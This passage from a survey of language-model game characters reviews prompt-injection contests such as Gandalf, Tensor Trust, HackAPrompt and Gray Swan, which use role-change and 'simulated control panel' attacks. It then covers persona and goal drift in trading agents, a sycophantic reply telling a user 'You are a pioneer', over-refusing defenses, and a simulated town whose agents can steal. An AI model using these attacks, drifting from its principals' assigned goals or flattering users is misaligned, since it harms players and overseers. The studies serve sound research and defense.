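An example with invented numbers shows how this happens. Suppose players ask the coach 100 questions. It always gets the same 72 right and the same 4 wrong, and it has a 50 percent chance of getting each of the other 24 right. On the first run it gets 12 of those 24 right, for a total of 84 right and 16 wrong. A developer then adds a sentence to the prompt that has no effect and asks the 16 failed questions again. The same 4 fail, but about half of the other 12 now come out right, so about 6 of the 16 failures, or 37.5 percent, appear to be fixed.

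Nothing has improved. If the developer had also asked the other 84 questions again, about 6 of the answers that were right by luck would have come out wrong, and the total would still be 84. Retesting only the failures inflates the score because it leaves out the answers that would change from right to wrong.

Liu and colleagues checked this by writing six fixes for known types of error, such as recommending a character the player could not use. Three of the fixes named particular characters and three stated a general principle. On average, the specific fixes recovered 39.1 percent of failing answers and the general ones 40.7 percent, only slightly more than the 38.4 percent that recovered with no fix. Across all the answers the fixes were meant to improve, good and bad, the average change was −0.6 points for the specific fixes and +0.7 for the general ones.

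They then tested Tencent's 15 groups of changes in the same way, using questions from the final period that nobody had used to develop them. Thirteen showed no gain beyond the ordinary variation between runs. Another raised correctness by 25.0 points on the questions it was meant for but lowered it by 20.8 points on other questions it affected. Only one met all the conditions for release. The developers had no good evidence that the 13 worked, though some may have had a small benefit, which a few hundred questions can be too few to detect.

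Some of the variation probably comes from the grading. The same model wrote the replies and judged them, with software checking facts such as which characters a player owned. Without those checks, the judge marked 11.7 percent of replies wrong and human experts marked 12.3 percent, but they often disagreed about which ones. The experts agreed with only 55.6 percent of the errors the judge flagged, and the judge missed nearly half of the errors the experts found. It may therefore have failed a good answer and then passed a slightly reworded one, which would look to the developer like a failure that went away by itself.

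Unlike many game characters, a coach has no secret to keep or treasure to give away, and players who want good advice have little reason to trick it. Liu and colleagues also left out casual conversation, refusals and anything the safety filter caught, which is where most attempts at mischief would be. Their results therefore provide little evidence about player exploitation or persona drift. The rerun problem, however, applies to any character whose model varies its replies. If Epic had asked Vader about food again after its hotfix and got one reply without swearing, that reply could have been luck, unless the patch was a fixed filter that always blocks certain words. Epic would have needed to ask many times, before and after the patch, and compare how often Vader swore.

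### AI Dungeon and the stories in its logs

AI Dungeon, a text adventure from Latitude, let players type any action and used a language model to continue the story. In 2021 its more advanced version ran on OpenAI's GPT-3. That spring, Wired reported that a new monitoring system had found players whose prompts led the game to write sexual scenes involving children. OpenAI told Latitude to act, and Latitude introduced a filter in April.

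The filter also flagged harmless text, such as a mention of an eight-year-old laptop. Players learned that Latitude's staff might read private stories that the filter had flagged. Many were furious, and some canceled their subscriptions. Some also complained that the game had made their stories sexual without prompting. If so, an investigator could not tell from the flag alone who was at fault, and would have to read back through the story to see whether the player or the model had first made it sexual.

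Later that year, Latitude said it would stop policing players over unpublished single-player stories and would instead limit what the model could write. A studio can now have a language model read the surrounding passage, which should rarely lead it to mistake a mention of a laptop for a mention of a child, though Vader's answer about British cigarettes got past much newer safeguards in 2025. Some characters also no longer need the studio's servers. Ella's models run on the player's own machine, so her conversations reach Krafton only if the software sends them. This eases one of the complaints against Latitude but can leave the studio with less to study.

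### Counts that only the studio has

Everstone could measure how often the bracket trick works in Where Winds Meet if it keeps the conversations. It would count the chats in which a player claimed a deed in brackets, calculate the share that ended in a reward, and compare that share across versions of the game. A studio can also check whether a complaint is justified. Experts examined 48 cases in which players had doubted what Tencent's coach told them and found that the coach had been right in 12, which the players' complaints alone would not have shown.

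The studio also chooses which counts to publish. In an interview with NVIDIA, which sells the graphics cards that Ally requires, Krafton's developers described testers who were pleased that Ally remembered their names and favorite weapons. They mentioned that players helped to show where Ally failed, but described none of those failures. Tencent's researchers also had an interest in making their system look good, and their summary leads with the 24-point gain from the offline experiment. But they also reported that 13 of the 15 groups of changes Tencent shipped had no measurable benefit, which is more believable because it does the company no credit. Krafton has given no comparable figures, so nobody outside the company can tell whether Ella's mistake about the care package was rare or common.

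## Public games in which players attack a language model

In some public games, players win by making a language model break its rules. The organizers keep a record of every attempt, including the failures, and several have released these records to researchers. The records are closer to safety data than any others from play. Epic, by contrast, penalized players who kept trying to make Darth Vader break his rules, and it never published how many had tried.

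### Passwords, a bank and a forbidden sentence

Gandalf, a web game from the security company Lakera, gives a model a password and asks the player to extract it. Each level protects the password differently. The player types a guess into a separate box, and the correct password opens the next level. Nobody has to judge the model's reply, and a leak counts even if the model spelled the password backwards or hid it in a poem. *Gandalf the Red* (Pfister, Volhejn and colleagues, 2025) reports more than a million players since May 2023. It analyzes data from a special version that ran in October and November 2024, in which 15,448 players sent 279,675 prompts. The software randomly assigned each player one of three OpenAI models and one of three jobs for it: general chat, summarizing text, or talking only about wizards.

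In Tensor Trust, players write both attacks and defenses. Each player has an account at a pretend bank and guards it with an access code and instructions meant to make OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo reply "access granted" only to someone who enters the code. An attacker who gets that reply without knowing the code steals part of the balance, and a failed attack earns the defender a little money. The reply counts only if it contains nothing but those two words and punctuation. In *Tensor Trust*, Toyer, Watkins and colleagues (2023) released a first dataset of 126,808 attacks with the players' consent. By 2024, Toyer and colleagues had more than 563,000 attacks and 118,000 defenses. Each attack record includes both sides' text, the model's full reply, the time, and a number for each player, so a researcher can follow one person from a first attempt to a successful attack.

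HackAPrompt was a 2023 contest with $37,500 in prizes. *Ignore This Title and HackAPrompt* (Schulhoff, Pinto and colleagues, 2023) reports that more than 2,800 people sent about 600,000 prompts. Each of ten challenges gave a model an ordinary job, such as translating into Spanish, and players had to make it produce a fixed boast or reveal a hidden key. Software compared the output with the target. Players solved nine challenges within days, although the organizers had thought their prompts were robust. Nobody solved the tenth, which accepted only emojis. Schulhoff and colleagues concluded that defenses made of instructions in the prompt do not work. Most research prototypes of language-model characters have no other defenses.

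All three games used models that are now old, so their success rates are only of historical interest. The players' tactics and the comparisons between defenses remain more relevant.

### How attacks spread and which defenses held

Tensor Trust shows players every attack on their own account, so a player who loses money can copy the attack and use it on someone else. Toyer and colleagues saw methods spread in waves. At first most players asked or ordered the model to let them in. Later many told it to play a talking door with a new access code. Then they moved to a rare word that this particular model handled strangely. Only 69,906 of the 126,808 attacks in the first release were distinct. When the best players kept reusing old attacks on weak accounts, the designers restricted what those players could type, for example by banning vowels.

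Because Gandalf assigned models and jobs at random, it allows fairer comparisons between defenses. With GPT-4 in general chat, players failed in 20 percent of their runs against a single sentence telling the model to keep the password secret. They failed in 43 percent when a filter also blocked certain words, and in 93 percent against a long prompt that listed the tricks to expect. Pfister and colleagues warn against ranking kinds of defense by these figures, because they put more work into the long prompt. Giving GPT-4 a narrow job also made it harder to beat. Players cleared an average of 1.73 levels in general chat, but 1.37 when it could talk only about wizards. This supports Krafton's decision to keep Ella from discussing anything outside the match.

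A defense can also look strong because the model refuses nearly everything. One small Llama 2 model resisted 66 percent of a set of Tensor Trust attacks, but it accepted the correct access code only 19 percent of the time. Pfister and colleagues wrote 60 innocent requests that sounded suspicious, such as a question about ciphers from school. With GPT-4, the level with the word filter blocked 26 percent of the requests that counted. A mystery game with that filter would often block innocent questions about the plot.

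Researchers can also use records of past games to test a rule that wasn't in force. Pfister and colleagues took attacks that had slipped past every individual check and found that ending a session after three flagged messages would have stopped 75 percent of them. But people who know they have three chances will use them more carefully, so the real benefit would probably be smaller. The rule works on a similar principle to Vader's habit of leaving the squad.

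### Contests on newer models

Later contests moved from passwords to agents that use tools. The security company Gray Swan AI ran one in 2025 with support from government institutes and leading AI companies. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports 271,588 attempts by 464 people on 13 models. Attackers hid instructions in something the agent would read, such as an email or a web page, and never addressed the agent directly. An attack succeeded only if the agent took a specified harmful action and then gave the user a final answer with no sign of it. Software checked the action in most scenarios, and a model usually judged the answer.

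Attempts succeeded 8.5 percent of the time against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.5 percent against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. Attacks that beat the strongest model also transferred best to other models. In a curated set, the 44 attacks that had worked on Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44 and 81 percent of the time on each of the other models, while none of those that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the weakest models, worked on Opus 4.5. In one family of attacks, the attacker told the agent that it was inside a simulation with a control panel. Near-copies worked in 21 of 41 scenarios and on nine models. Such a story could be harder for a model playing a game character to recognize as an attack, because the character already lives in a made-up world.

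Microsoft researchers helped to organize an email contest in which defenders could adapt as well as attackers. *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) reports that 839 participants made 461,640 attempts to get an email assistant to send a message its user had not asked for. After the first phase, the organizers strengthened the defenses and blocked close paraphrases of earlier attacks, which forced players to find new ones. About 29,000 distinct prompts triggered the forbidden action, but only about 3,000 of those also escaped detection. A model later used techniques from the second phase to write 500 new attacks, of which 90 worked on GPT-5.4-mini and 10 on GPT-5.2.

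By mid-2026, automated attackers were doing much of this work. *GPT-Red* (2026) describes a model trained to attack other models, which substantially outperformed the human players on scenarios from the Gray Swan contest. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) used no players. Its strongest automated method had confirmed successes on 8.8 percent of harmful requests with Claude Fable 5.1, 8.5 percent with Opus 4.8 and 5.0 percent with Fable 5. These figures can't be meaningfully compared with the 0.5 percent for the older Opus 4.5, because they give the share of requests that an attacker eventually got through, often after rewriting a prompt, while the older figure gives the share of single attempts that succeeded.

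### Several success rates from the same game

The choice of what to count matters just as much within one game.

| Records | What one counts | Share that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| HackAPrompt | Practice prompts | 7.7% |
| HackAPrompt | Prompts submitted for a score | 83.2% |
| HackAPrompt | Challenges that someone solved | 9 of 10 |
| Gandalf, GPT-3.5 with a word filter | Prompts | At most 4.7% |
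| Gandalf, GPT-3.5 with a word filter | Players' runs at the level | 48% |
| Gandalf, all defended versions | Versions that someone broke | 44 of 45 |
| Gray Swan contest, Claude Opus 4.5 | Attempts | 0.5% |
| Gray Swan contest, Claude Opus 4.5 | Scenarios that someone broke | 13 of 37 |

HackAPrompt's two prompt rates differ because players practiced first and then submitted what had worked. The Gandalf rows for GPT-3.5 follow from two figures for general chat. Of every 100 runs at that level, 48 ended with the correct password, and the winners needed 21.1 prompts on average. That makes 48 × 21.1, or about 1,013 prompts, for 48 successes:

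48 / 1,013 ≈ 4.7%

This leaves out the 52 players who lost. If each of them had sent 20 prompts, they would have added 1,040 prompts and no successes, and the rate would fall to 2.3 percent. When a losing player keeps trying, the success rate per attempt falls and the defense looks stronger, although the share of players who beat it stays the same.

Success rates counted by player are also hard to interpret. Gandalf's hardest general-chat level combined all the defenses, and 0.7 percent of all players beat it. Pfister and colleagues report that 2.9 percent of those who played the level beat it, but they also report success in 19 percent of runs at the level with GPT-3.5, 22 percent with GPT-4 and none with GPT-4o-mini. The 2.9 percent matches 0.7 divided by 24.4, the percentage of players who had cleared every earlier level, so its denominator probably includes people who reached the last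 level and never typed anything. Even the 22 percent comes from a select group, because everyone who reached the level had already beaten the other defenses.

Attack success rates can also depend on less visible choices about which attacks to include and how to weight them. *Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) covers an agent-security competition whose organizers replayed recorded attacks on several models. Attacks on GPT-5.4 succeeded in 19.4 percent of all replays. The rate was 29.5 percent when each group of attacks counted equally regardless of size, and 7.3 percent in a smaller set that excluded attacks people had originally developed against GPT-5.4. The 7.3 percent figure shows how often attacks made for other models work on GPT-5.4, but it would mislead someone whose opponents can practice on GPT-5.4 itself.

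For a secret in a game's plot, the count by defense matters most. Once one player finds a reliable method and posts it, as Hakkix did with the echo method in Where Winds Meet, everyone else can succeed on the first try. The count by attempt is more useful to a studio deciding whether a filter is worth having, though it can still depend on a few people. In the Gray Swan contest, the four most widely applicable families of attacks each came entirely from a single player, four players in all.

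### A nobleman's secret and accidental leaks

All these games test either assistants or characters that only guard a password. Shiomi and colleagues tested something closer to a game character, John, the nobleman with a past in a secret society called the Shadow Council. They ran him on a 3.8-billion-parameter model on an ordinary computer, read his 30 replies themselves, and counted three leaks.

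That count includes two doubtful cases. One is the reply in which John is only amazed, and the other is a reply in which he has merely heard whispers about how far the Council's influence reaches, which any townsman might say. Only the third reply, in which he says he seeks the Council's knowledge for the good of all, comes near to a confession. The range is therefore one to three leaks in 30, too few to compare the kinds of attack. Such leaks are harder to count than leaked passwords because a character can reveal a secret about his past by degrees. As in Gandalf, a mystery game could require players to name John's secret to finish the quest. Its logs would then show which conversations had revealed the secret, as long as players hadn't looked up the answer.

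Shiomi and colleagues also had no innocent messages for comparison, so John might have mentioned the Council even in reply to a greeting. Pfister and colleagues did test Gandalf with about a thousand harmless prompts. GPT-3.5 openly gave away the password in 3.9 percent of its replies when it had no instruction to keep it secret, and in none when it did. But the password was an ordinary word such as "impeccable", and it also appeared in unrelated answers, for instance in praise of a band's musicianship. With GPT-4 this happened in 0.7 percent of replies without a defense and in 5.0 percent with the long defensive prompt. Warning the model about the word at length may have made it more likely to use it. A player who wasn't looking for a secret would hardly notice these leaks, but they happened without an attacker, and researchers could not have found them in the game's own records because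 everyone in those records was attacking.

For the same reason, attack games don't show how many of a studio's own players would try. Suppose half of the players who try to get Marta to reveal her brother succeed. If 1 percent of all players try, she reveals him to one player in 200, and if 60 percent try, she reveals him to three in ten. An attack game can provide the success rate if its players resemble the studio's, but the studio has to measure the share who try in its own game. The Gray Swan players also had advantages over most real attackers. They could see the conversation and knew exactly which action to trigger, and the organizers had asked companies to switch off their extra filters. Dziemian and colleagues therefore call their rates an upper bound for single-turn attacks and warn against reading them as real-world frequencies.

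## Experiments on whether a character keeps its persona and its goal

Attack games show how a model behaves under deliberate pressure from players, but they reveal little about how a character goes wrong by itself as a conversation or a job grows longer. Researchers have studied that kind of failure in controlled experiments, where they set the persona or the goal and run the same situation many times. Few of these experiments use games, though some of the personas come from films and novels.

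### Scoring a persona turn by turn

To measure persona drift, a researcher pauses the conversation at intervals and asks the character a fixed set of probe questions, whose answers should show whether it still fits its persona. The researcher scores the answers, removes the probes from the conversation so they can't influence later turns, and plots the score by turn.

Marta the innkeeper should be curt and know nothing beyond her valley. Suppose a tester asks her five questions, such as what she thinks of the capital's new tax, and counts the answers that are both curt and ignorant. She gets five out of five at the start, four after 10 exchanges, three after 20 and two after 30. Her score has fallen from 1.0 to 0.4, or

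(0.4 − 1.0) / 30 = −0.02 per exchange

The tester also needs a baseline, which is the score of the same model with no persona. If the baseline is 0.2, because one of the model's answers happens to be brief and vague, then Marta's score could have fallen by at most 0.8. It fell by 0.6, which is three quarters of the way to the baseline.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, built an early automated version of this test. Two copies of a model talked to each other, each with its own instruction. The researchers then went back to each round, replaced one speaker's message with a probe question, and scored the answer with code. For an instruction to reply in French, for example, a language detector estimated the probability that the answer was French. Over 200 conversations with the largest Llama 2 chat model, obedience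 to the instruction fell significantly within eight rounds. The tested copy also began to follow its partner's instruction, so a copy told to speak only French might start to sound joyful because its partner had been told to. The models date from 2023, so these results don't show how long a current model would stay in character.

In *Persistent Personas?*, Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) ran much longer tests, with conversations of more than 100 rounds. They tested seven models with eight personas of the sort a game might use, including HAL 9000 and the vampire Lestat. Some conversations were interviews about the character's life, and others were series of ordinary requests, such as a shortbread recipe or a plan for four days in Lyon. The personas faded in both, but more when the character had tasks to do. On a personality test, the characters moved away from their assigned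 traits and toward those of the same model without a persona. Even the longest conversations filled less than three quarters of the text a model could take in, so the persona description had not been cut off. A game's shopkeeper who mostly takes orders may therefore lose its persona sooner than one who mostly chats.

### Reminders slow the drift

Like Marta, the models in these experiments drifted even though their instructions were at the top of every prompt. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* tests whether repeating the persona later in the conversation reduces drift. GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen 3.6 35B each played a student with ADHD symptoms who tells a friend about the school day. Another model played the friend, and there were 1,200 conversations of 28 turns each.

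After every four turns, the same four models rated the student's recent behavior on 18 symptoms, for a total between 0 and 54. The researchers asked no probe questions. They cite earlier studies in which models kept answering direct questions in character while their spontaneous behavior drifted, so measuring drift with probe questions can make a character look steadier than it would to players.

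Some students got the whole persona again, and others got two sentences telling them to remember it. These reminders came either three times per conversation on a fixed schedule or whenever the score differed from its first value by more than about four points. In a final group, a monitoring model compared the latest ratings with the first ones and wrote a short instruction about whichever symptoms had changed.

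| Reminder | First score | Last score | Reduction in rate of decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.5 | 7.6 | |
| Two sentences, fixed schedule | 26.9 | 10.9 | 22% |
| Two sentences, when the score moved | 26.6 | 10.6 | 27% |
| Whole persona, fixed schedule | 26.3 | 13.2 | 35% |
| Whole persona, when the score moved | 26.2 | 12.9 | 38% |
| Tailored instruction, when the score moved | 26.6 | 18.9 | 87% |

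The last column covers the period after reminders could first take effect. Sending reminders when the score moved had no clear advantage over sending them on a fixed schedule. It also took more reminders, a median of four or five instead of three for students with the same texts. A monitor like this can react only after some drift has happened.

The 87 percent probably overstates how well the monitor worked, because the monitor coached the student on the same 18 symptoms that later determined the score. It also tried to restore the student's early behavior, whether or not that behavior had matched the persona, so a Marta who started out too friendly would have stayed that way.

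The software deleted each reminder after the next reply. Among students whose reminders repeated the whole persona on the fixed schedule, the score rose by an average of 0.8 points between ratings when a reminder came in between and fell by an average of 5.2 points when none did. The second figure includes the early fall before any reminder was due. A studio that relies on reminders would probably have to repeat them often. Some of the decline may be natural, because a student who has already described losing the homework has less left to tell, but nobody rated real students for comparison.

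### Why personas fade

One proposed cause of the drift is weakening attention. As a model writes, it gives each piece of the earlier text a weight, called attention, that determines how much that piece influences the next word. Li and colleagues tracked the share of attention that went to the opening instruction in a smaller Llama 2 model. The share stayed almost level while the model wrote a reply but dropped between replies, after the other speaker's message came in. They acknowledge that this shows only that attention and obedience fell together. When they forced a model to give the instruction more weight, it obeyed better but scored somewhat lower on a general knowledge test. That is consistent with their explanation, but extra weight might reduce drift whatever its cause.

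A second possibility is that the model drifts back toward the helpful assistant that companies train chat models to be. The personality tests by Luz de Araujo and colleagues are consistent with this, because the characters drifted toward the model's default rather than in random directions.

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), a team that included Anthropic researchers, studied how three open models internally represent their assistant persona. They had each model play up to 275 roles and recorded its activations, the numbers it computes internally as it produces text. They then subtracted the average activations for the roles from the average for the model's ordinary replies. The difference is a direction in the space of activations, and a reply's position along it indicates how much the model is behaving like its usual assistant persona.

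In one conversation, Qwen 3 32B played a broker of inside information. Questions about the broker's background moved the model away from the assistant end of the scale, and requests for practical explanations moved it back. After enough explanations, its replies were within the assistant's usual range. It then refused to help with a fake passport in half of the reruns, although it had answered every earlier unethical request. This is a single case, but it could explain why Luz de Araujo and colleagues saw personas fade more during tasks.

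In a larger set of simulated conversations, the latest message strongly predicted how assistant-like the next reply would be. If the same is true of characters, Marta's slide depends on what players ask as well as how long they talk. A question about tax law might pull her toward the assistant, and one about her childhood might bring her back. The simulated conversations began with the plain assistant, however. It drifted away from its usual persona when simulated users confided emotional troubles or pressed it about its own consciousness, even though they weren't trying to trick it.

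To hold the assistant in place, Lu and colleagues set a floor on the activations:

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here h is the model's activations at one layer, v is the assistant direction with length 1, ⟨h, v⟩ is the position along it, and τ is the floor. If the position is 3 and the floor is 5, the minimum is −2, and the formula adds 2 units of v to bring the position up to 5. If the position is 7, nothing changes. Applying the floor to several layers at once cut harmful replies to a set of persona-based jailbreaks by nearly 60 percent without reducing the models' scores on tests of ability.

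A game studio would want the reverse, a ceiling that keeps Marta from becoming too much of an assistant. Swapping min for max gives one, but Lu and colleagues did not test it on characters. Their other results suggest it would have drawbacks. Pushing models away from the assistant made them take on roles more fully (Qwen, playing an economist, said it was born in São Paulo), but a harder push produced mystical prose in two of the models, and harmful replies became slightly more common. Similarly, Luz de Araujo and colleagues found that their characters were at first more willing than the plain model to go along with harmful requests, and became more cautious as the persona faded. A studio that stops its villain from drifting may therefore also keep him more willing to go along with such requests, such as explaining how to poison someone.

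A third suggested cause is agreement with the user. Training rewards models for answers that people like, which may make it hard for them to stay rude or ignorant with someone friendly. The copies that took on their partner's instruction are the most direct evidence, though they may have just imitated the text in front of them. Lu and colleagues also describe a simulated user who kept insisting that Qwen was conscious. Qwen hedged at first but later told the user, "You are a pioneer of the new kind of mind". Here agreement drew the model away from its assistant persona, so agreement and the pull toward that persona don't always work in the same direction. None of these studies varied how agreeable a model was while holding everything else constant, so this explanation is the least tested of the three.

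### What players notice

All of these curves come from conversations in which software played the user or the questions were fixed in advance. Studies with real players have instead examined the experience of playing. *Symbolically Scaffolded Play* (2025) cites earlier work in which players found language-model characters engaging and surprising but quickly noticed contradictions and breakdowns. In *LLM-Powered NPCs*, Trukhin, Isaksson and Eladhari (2026) interviewed and observed people who played Skyrim with Mantella, a mod that lets the game's characters talk freely. Conversations felt more natural and characters seemed to develop personalities of their own, but the study also found problems with coherence and a need for guardrails to keep the story consistent.

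*The Double-Edged Sword of Open-Ended Interaction* (Hsu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized experiment with 130 people. Half played a campus game with characters run mainly by GPT-4.1-mini, and half played the same game with scripted characters and preset replies. The language-model version took more mental effort, partly because players had to phrase their own messages and partly because they were unsure how a character would respond. Players of that version felt more autonomy but trusted the system less, and overall enjoyment did not differ significantly between the groups. The players who typed freely were also the ones who got generated replies, so the experiment can't separate the effects of the two. It didn't measure drift, but the results suggest that unpredictable characters have drawbacks for players even when nothing goes badly wrong.

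### A fund manager under pressure

Experiments on goal drift need a task in which each action shows which goal the agent is serving. Arike and colleagues built a stock-trading simulation in which a model manages a fund, quarter by quarter. The prompt gives it one goal, such as minimizing the carbon emissions of the companies in its portfolio. Stocks that suit this goal are bad for profit, and vice versa, so each purchase serves either the assigned goal or profit.

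The researchers then applied pressure. The agent read news of more profitable rivals and emails from unhappy stakeholders, and once it had drifted, it read praise for the new direction. None of these messages ordered it to change its goal. The score for wrong actions is

GD(actions) = φ_b − φ_e

where φ_b is the share of available money that the agent puts into the right stocks in a calm run, and φ_e is the share under test. If an agent invests 80 percent correctly when left alone and 60 percent under pressure, the score is 0.2. A negative result counts as zero.

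The score for inaction applies when the agent must first pursue the opposite goal for a while and then return to its main one. It compares the shares of the final portfolio that are still in the wrong stocks:

GD(inaction) = ψ_e − ψ_b

An agent that ends with 30 percent in the wrong stocks, compared with 5 percent in the calm run, scores 0.25. It may have bought none of those stocks since the switch. Marta made the same kind of mistake when she cut her prices for a festival and never restored them.

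All four models drifted under pressure when the prompt simply stated the goal of maximizing profit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o scored above 0.9, and the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini scored between 0.5 and 0.6. When the goal was low emissions, scores ranged from 0.25 to 0.37. An extra passage telling the agent that this was its "one and only goal" sharply reduced the drift. The drift from the profit goal may not be a failure, since a fund manager who listens to stakeholders worried about polluted groundwater is not obviously misbehaving, and the simple prompt contained no instruction to ignore them.

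Switching goals was harder, even with the stronger prompt. Claude 3.5 Sonnet bought no wrong stocks in 240 runs and only occasionally failed to sell old ones. Haiku bought almost no wrong stocks without added pressure, but it kept more of its old stocks after a longer first phase. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after a first phase of 16 quarters. Scores were consistently higher for inaction than for wrong actions.

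To find the cause of the drift, Arike and colleagues replaced the whole first phase with one message of meaningless filler of the same length, and drift mostly fell to low levels. When they kept the phase but replaced the agent's own replies with nonsense, agents with more nonsense in their history strayed further from the goal. Agents thus seem to continue whatever pattern their history contains, although most of the supporting correlations were not statistically significant. The filler result counts against the idea that a goal fades merely because a lot of text comes after it. It doesn't rule out Li and colleagues' account, because they measured attention dropping from one turn to the next, and the filler was a single message.

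### Inheriting another agent's mistakes

Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the trading experiment with newer models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B. They scored the portfolio as it stood at each step:

GD = 0.5 − 0.5 × (right − wrong) / total

If the whole budget is invested, this score equals the share of money in the wrong stocks. With 70 percent of the money in the right stocks and 30 percent in the wrong ones, the score is 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.3. An agent that corrects itself can bring the score back to zero, which was not possible with Arike and colleagues' running total for actions.

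Under pressure alone, the newer models hardly drifted in 30 steps. The researchers then had them take over from GPT-4o mini partway through a run, after it had drifted. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued in the wrong direction. Versions of Gemini and Claude that reason before answering generally seemed to recognize the right goal but struggled to pursue it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini recovered consistently.

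After a long first phase with a different goal, several models put each quarter's new money into stocks that fit the current goal but didn't sell the old ones. GPT-5-mini also failed to recover fully with an earlier prompt that didn't explicitly include existing holdings in the budget, but it did recover with clearer wording. Some apparent drift is therefore a misreading of an ambiguous instruction. Ambiguity doesn't explain all of it, because the other models improved only slightly or not at all with the clearer wording.

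The researchers also tested whether models that rank the system prompt above a user's message are less prone to drift. Qwen3-235B followed the system prompt fairly well when a user's message openly contradicted it, yet inherited drift easily. Gemini usually obeyed the user in that test but switched goals without trouble in another. A model's ability to resist a contrary order seems to be separate from its ability to avoid repeating its own past behavior.

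In a second setting, an emergency room, the models had to put insured patients ahead of uninsured ones while critically ill patients died waiting. Most recovered well after taking over from GPT-4o mini, perhaps because sorting a queue is simpler than rebalancing a portfolio. The setting also shows that drift is different from bad conduct. An agent that started treating the sickest patients first would have counted as drifting, but many people would prefer it to one that followed its instructions.

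If an agent's history can mislead it, one remedy is to store the plan outside the conversation. Arjmandi (2026), in *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes*, did this for an agent playing puzzle games from the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark. Ordinary code kept the plan and checked the model's proposals against it. The agent never abandoned the stored plan. In the runs without storage, it was counted as abandoning the plan on essentially every scored step, but the code had worked out that plan in the background and never showed it to the agent. The result comes from a few runs of one game, and the agent completed no level in any of the study's 52 runs.

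### A false goal in Pokémon

Google's technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes this problem in an agent built on Gemini 2.5 Pro and instructed to beat Pokémon Blue. In that game, a thirsty guard blocks the way until the player brings him a drink from a vending machine. In later remakes, he wants an item called TEA, which doesn't exist in the original. The model confused the two versions and spent many hours looking for the TEA or trying to hand it over.

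The agent's memory helps explain why such errors last. The agent kept a list of goals. Every 100 turns, the software replaced the record of recent actions with a summary, and every 1,000 turns it compressed the summaries again. Suppose the model meets the guard on turn 90 and writes down that it must find the TEA. On turn 100, the details of the meeting disappear, and the summary records that the guard wants TEA. The model then searches for 100 turns without success, and the new summary records that it has not found the TEA yet, which gives it a reason to keep searching.

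If the model had a 10 percent chance of noticing the mistake at each summary, the mistake would survive ten summaries with probability

0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35

so about a third of such errors would last 1,000 turns. The 10 percent is invented, and the real chance probably falls as the error spreads. The report calls this "context poisoning": once the goals and summaries all contain the false claim, correcting one of them isn't enough, because the others reintroduce it. In another case, the model hoped that walking into a house and out again would make a guard move.

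Every 25 turns, a second copy of Gemini read the same material and tried to point out hallucinations. According to the report, this critic sometimes contributed to the fixations. A critic that reads the same false notes has little other evidence to check them against. A check against the game's item list would have caught the TEA error immediately. For the second run, the developer told the model to play as a complete newcomer and disregard what it knew about Pokémon. The model avoided several of the earlier mistakes, though the instruction may also have kept it from using some useful knowledge.

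The model was acting on an invented fact that persisted in its memory. It never gave up on beating the game, but an observer who saw hours of play without progress could easily mistake the problem for goal drift. False memories can also mislead game characters with long-term memory. If Marta's notes wrongly record that a regular stole her silver, she may turn him away for weeks, whether the note came from her own confusion, a player's lie or another character's gossip.

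### Keeping the voice and losing the task

Marta could pass every probe question all winter, as curt and ignorant as ever, while giving away enough rooms to ruin the inn. She can keep her persona while failing at her goal because the persona shows in each reply, whereas the goal depends on the combined effect of her decisions. One reply in character restores her voice, at least for the moment, but to get back to her goal she may have to undo earlier decisions, such as raising prices she cut in the autumn. Reminding her of the goal doesn't reverse those decisions. The trading agents that recognized the right goal but still held the wrong stocks had this problem.

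A character can also lose its persona while getting better at answering requests. In Luz de Araujo and colleagues' interviews, the characters at first answered general requests, such as converting a decimal number to binary, worse than the same model with no persona. As the interviews went on, their personas faded and their answers improved until they were about as good as those of the model without a persona. A studio that tracked only how well its characters handled requests would have seen an improvement and missed the loss of persona.

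## Simulated towns where agents live together for days or weeks

Marta the innkeeper can go wrong because of what a player tells her or what her own notes contain. In a simulated town, her neighbors are also language-model characters, so one character's lie or punch can enter another's memory and affect what it does days later. The best-known early example is Smallville, a village of 25 "generative agents" that a Stanford team built in 2023. Shaastra's *How AI agents' societies evolve* (2026) says it ran for 48 hours. The agents made friends, met at a pub and, after a researcher suggested a Valentine's Day party, asked each other out. The faults the Stanford team reported were mild. Some agents entered shops after closing time, and the party's host rarely turned down a suggestion, even one for a Shakespeare reading that did not suit her.

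In 2024 the company Altera put up to about 1,000 agents into Minecraft for Project Sid. Within four hours of real time, or 12 days in the game, the agents specialized in different jobs, paid taxes and spread a religion. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) describes a town that ran for much longer and where agents had explicit ways to commit crimes. That town has become the most widely reported case of agents misbehaving in a simulated society.

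### A town where energy runs out

Emergence AI, a New York company, built the town for ten agents. It has more than 40 places, follows New York's time and weather, and lets agents read the news and search the web. Each agent has more than 120 tools, many of which work only in certain places. For example, an agent has to be at the town hall to vote and at the police station to file a complaint.

The agents have three kinds of memory: a searchable log that the software keeps of events and conversations, a diary that each agent writes, and a record of each agent's relationship with every other agent, including how much it trusts them.

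Each agent's energy falls constantly, and an agent whose energy reaches zero dies permanently. Recharging costs credits. Each agent starts with three and can earn more by presenting its achievements to the others, who vote on who deserves a grant. Agents can also give credits away or steal them. Any agent can propose a law, and if 70 percent approve, a program carries it out. Agents can vote to amend the constitution, add a tool or permanently remove an agent.

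Akkil and colleagues ran five copies of this town for 15 days each, with the same roles, rules and starting conditions. In four of them, a single model ran all ten agents. In the fifth, Claude and GPT-5-mini ran two agents each, and Grok and Gemini three each. The researchers chose cheaper models, and newer ones have since overtaken all four.

### Deaths and crimes

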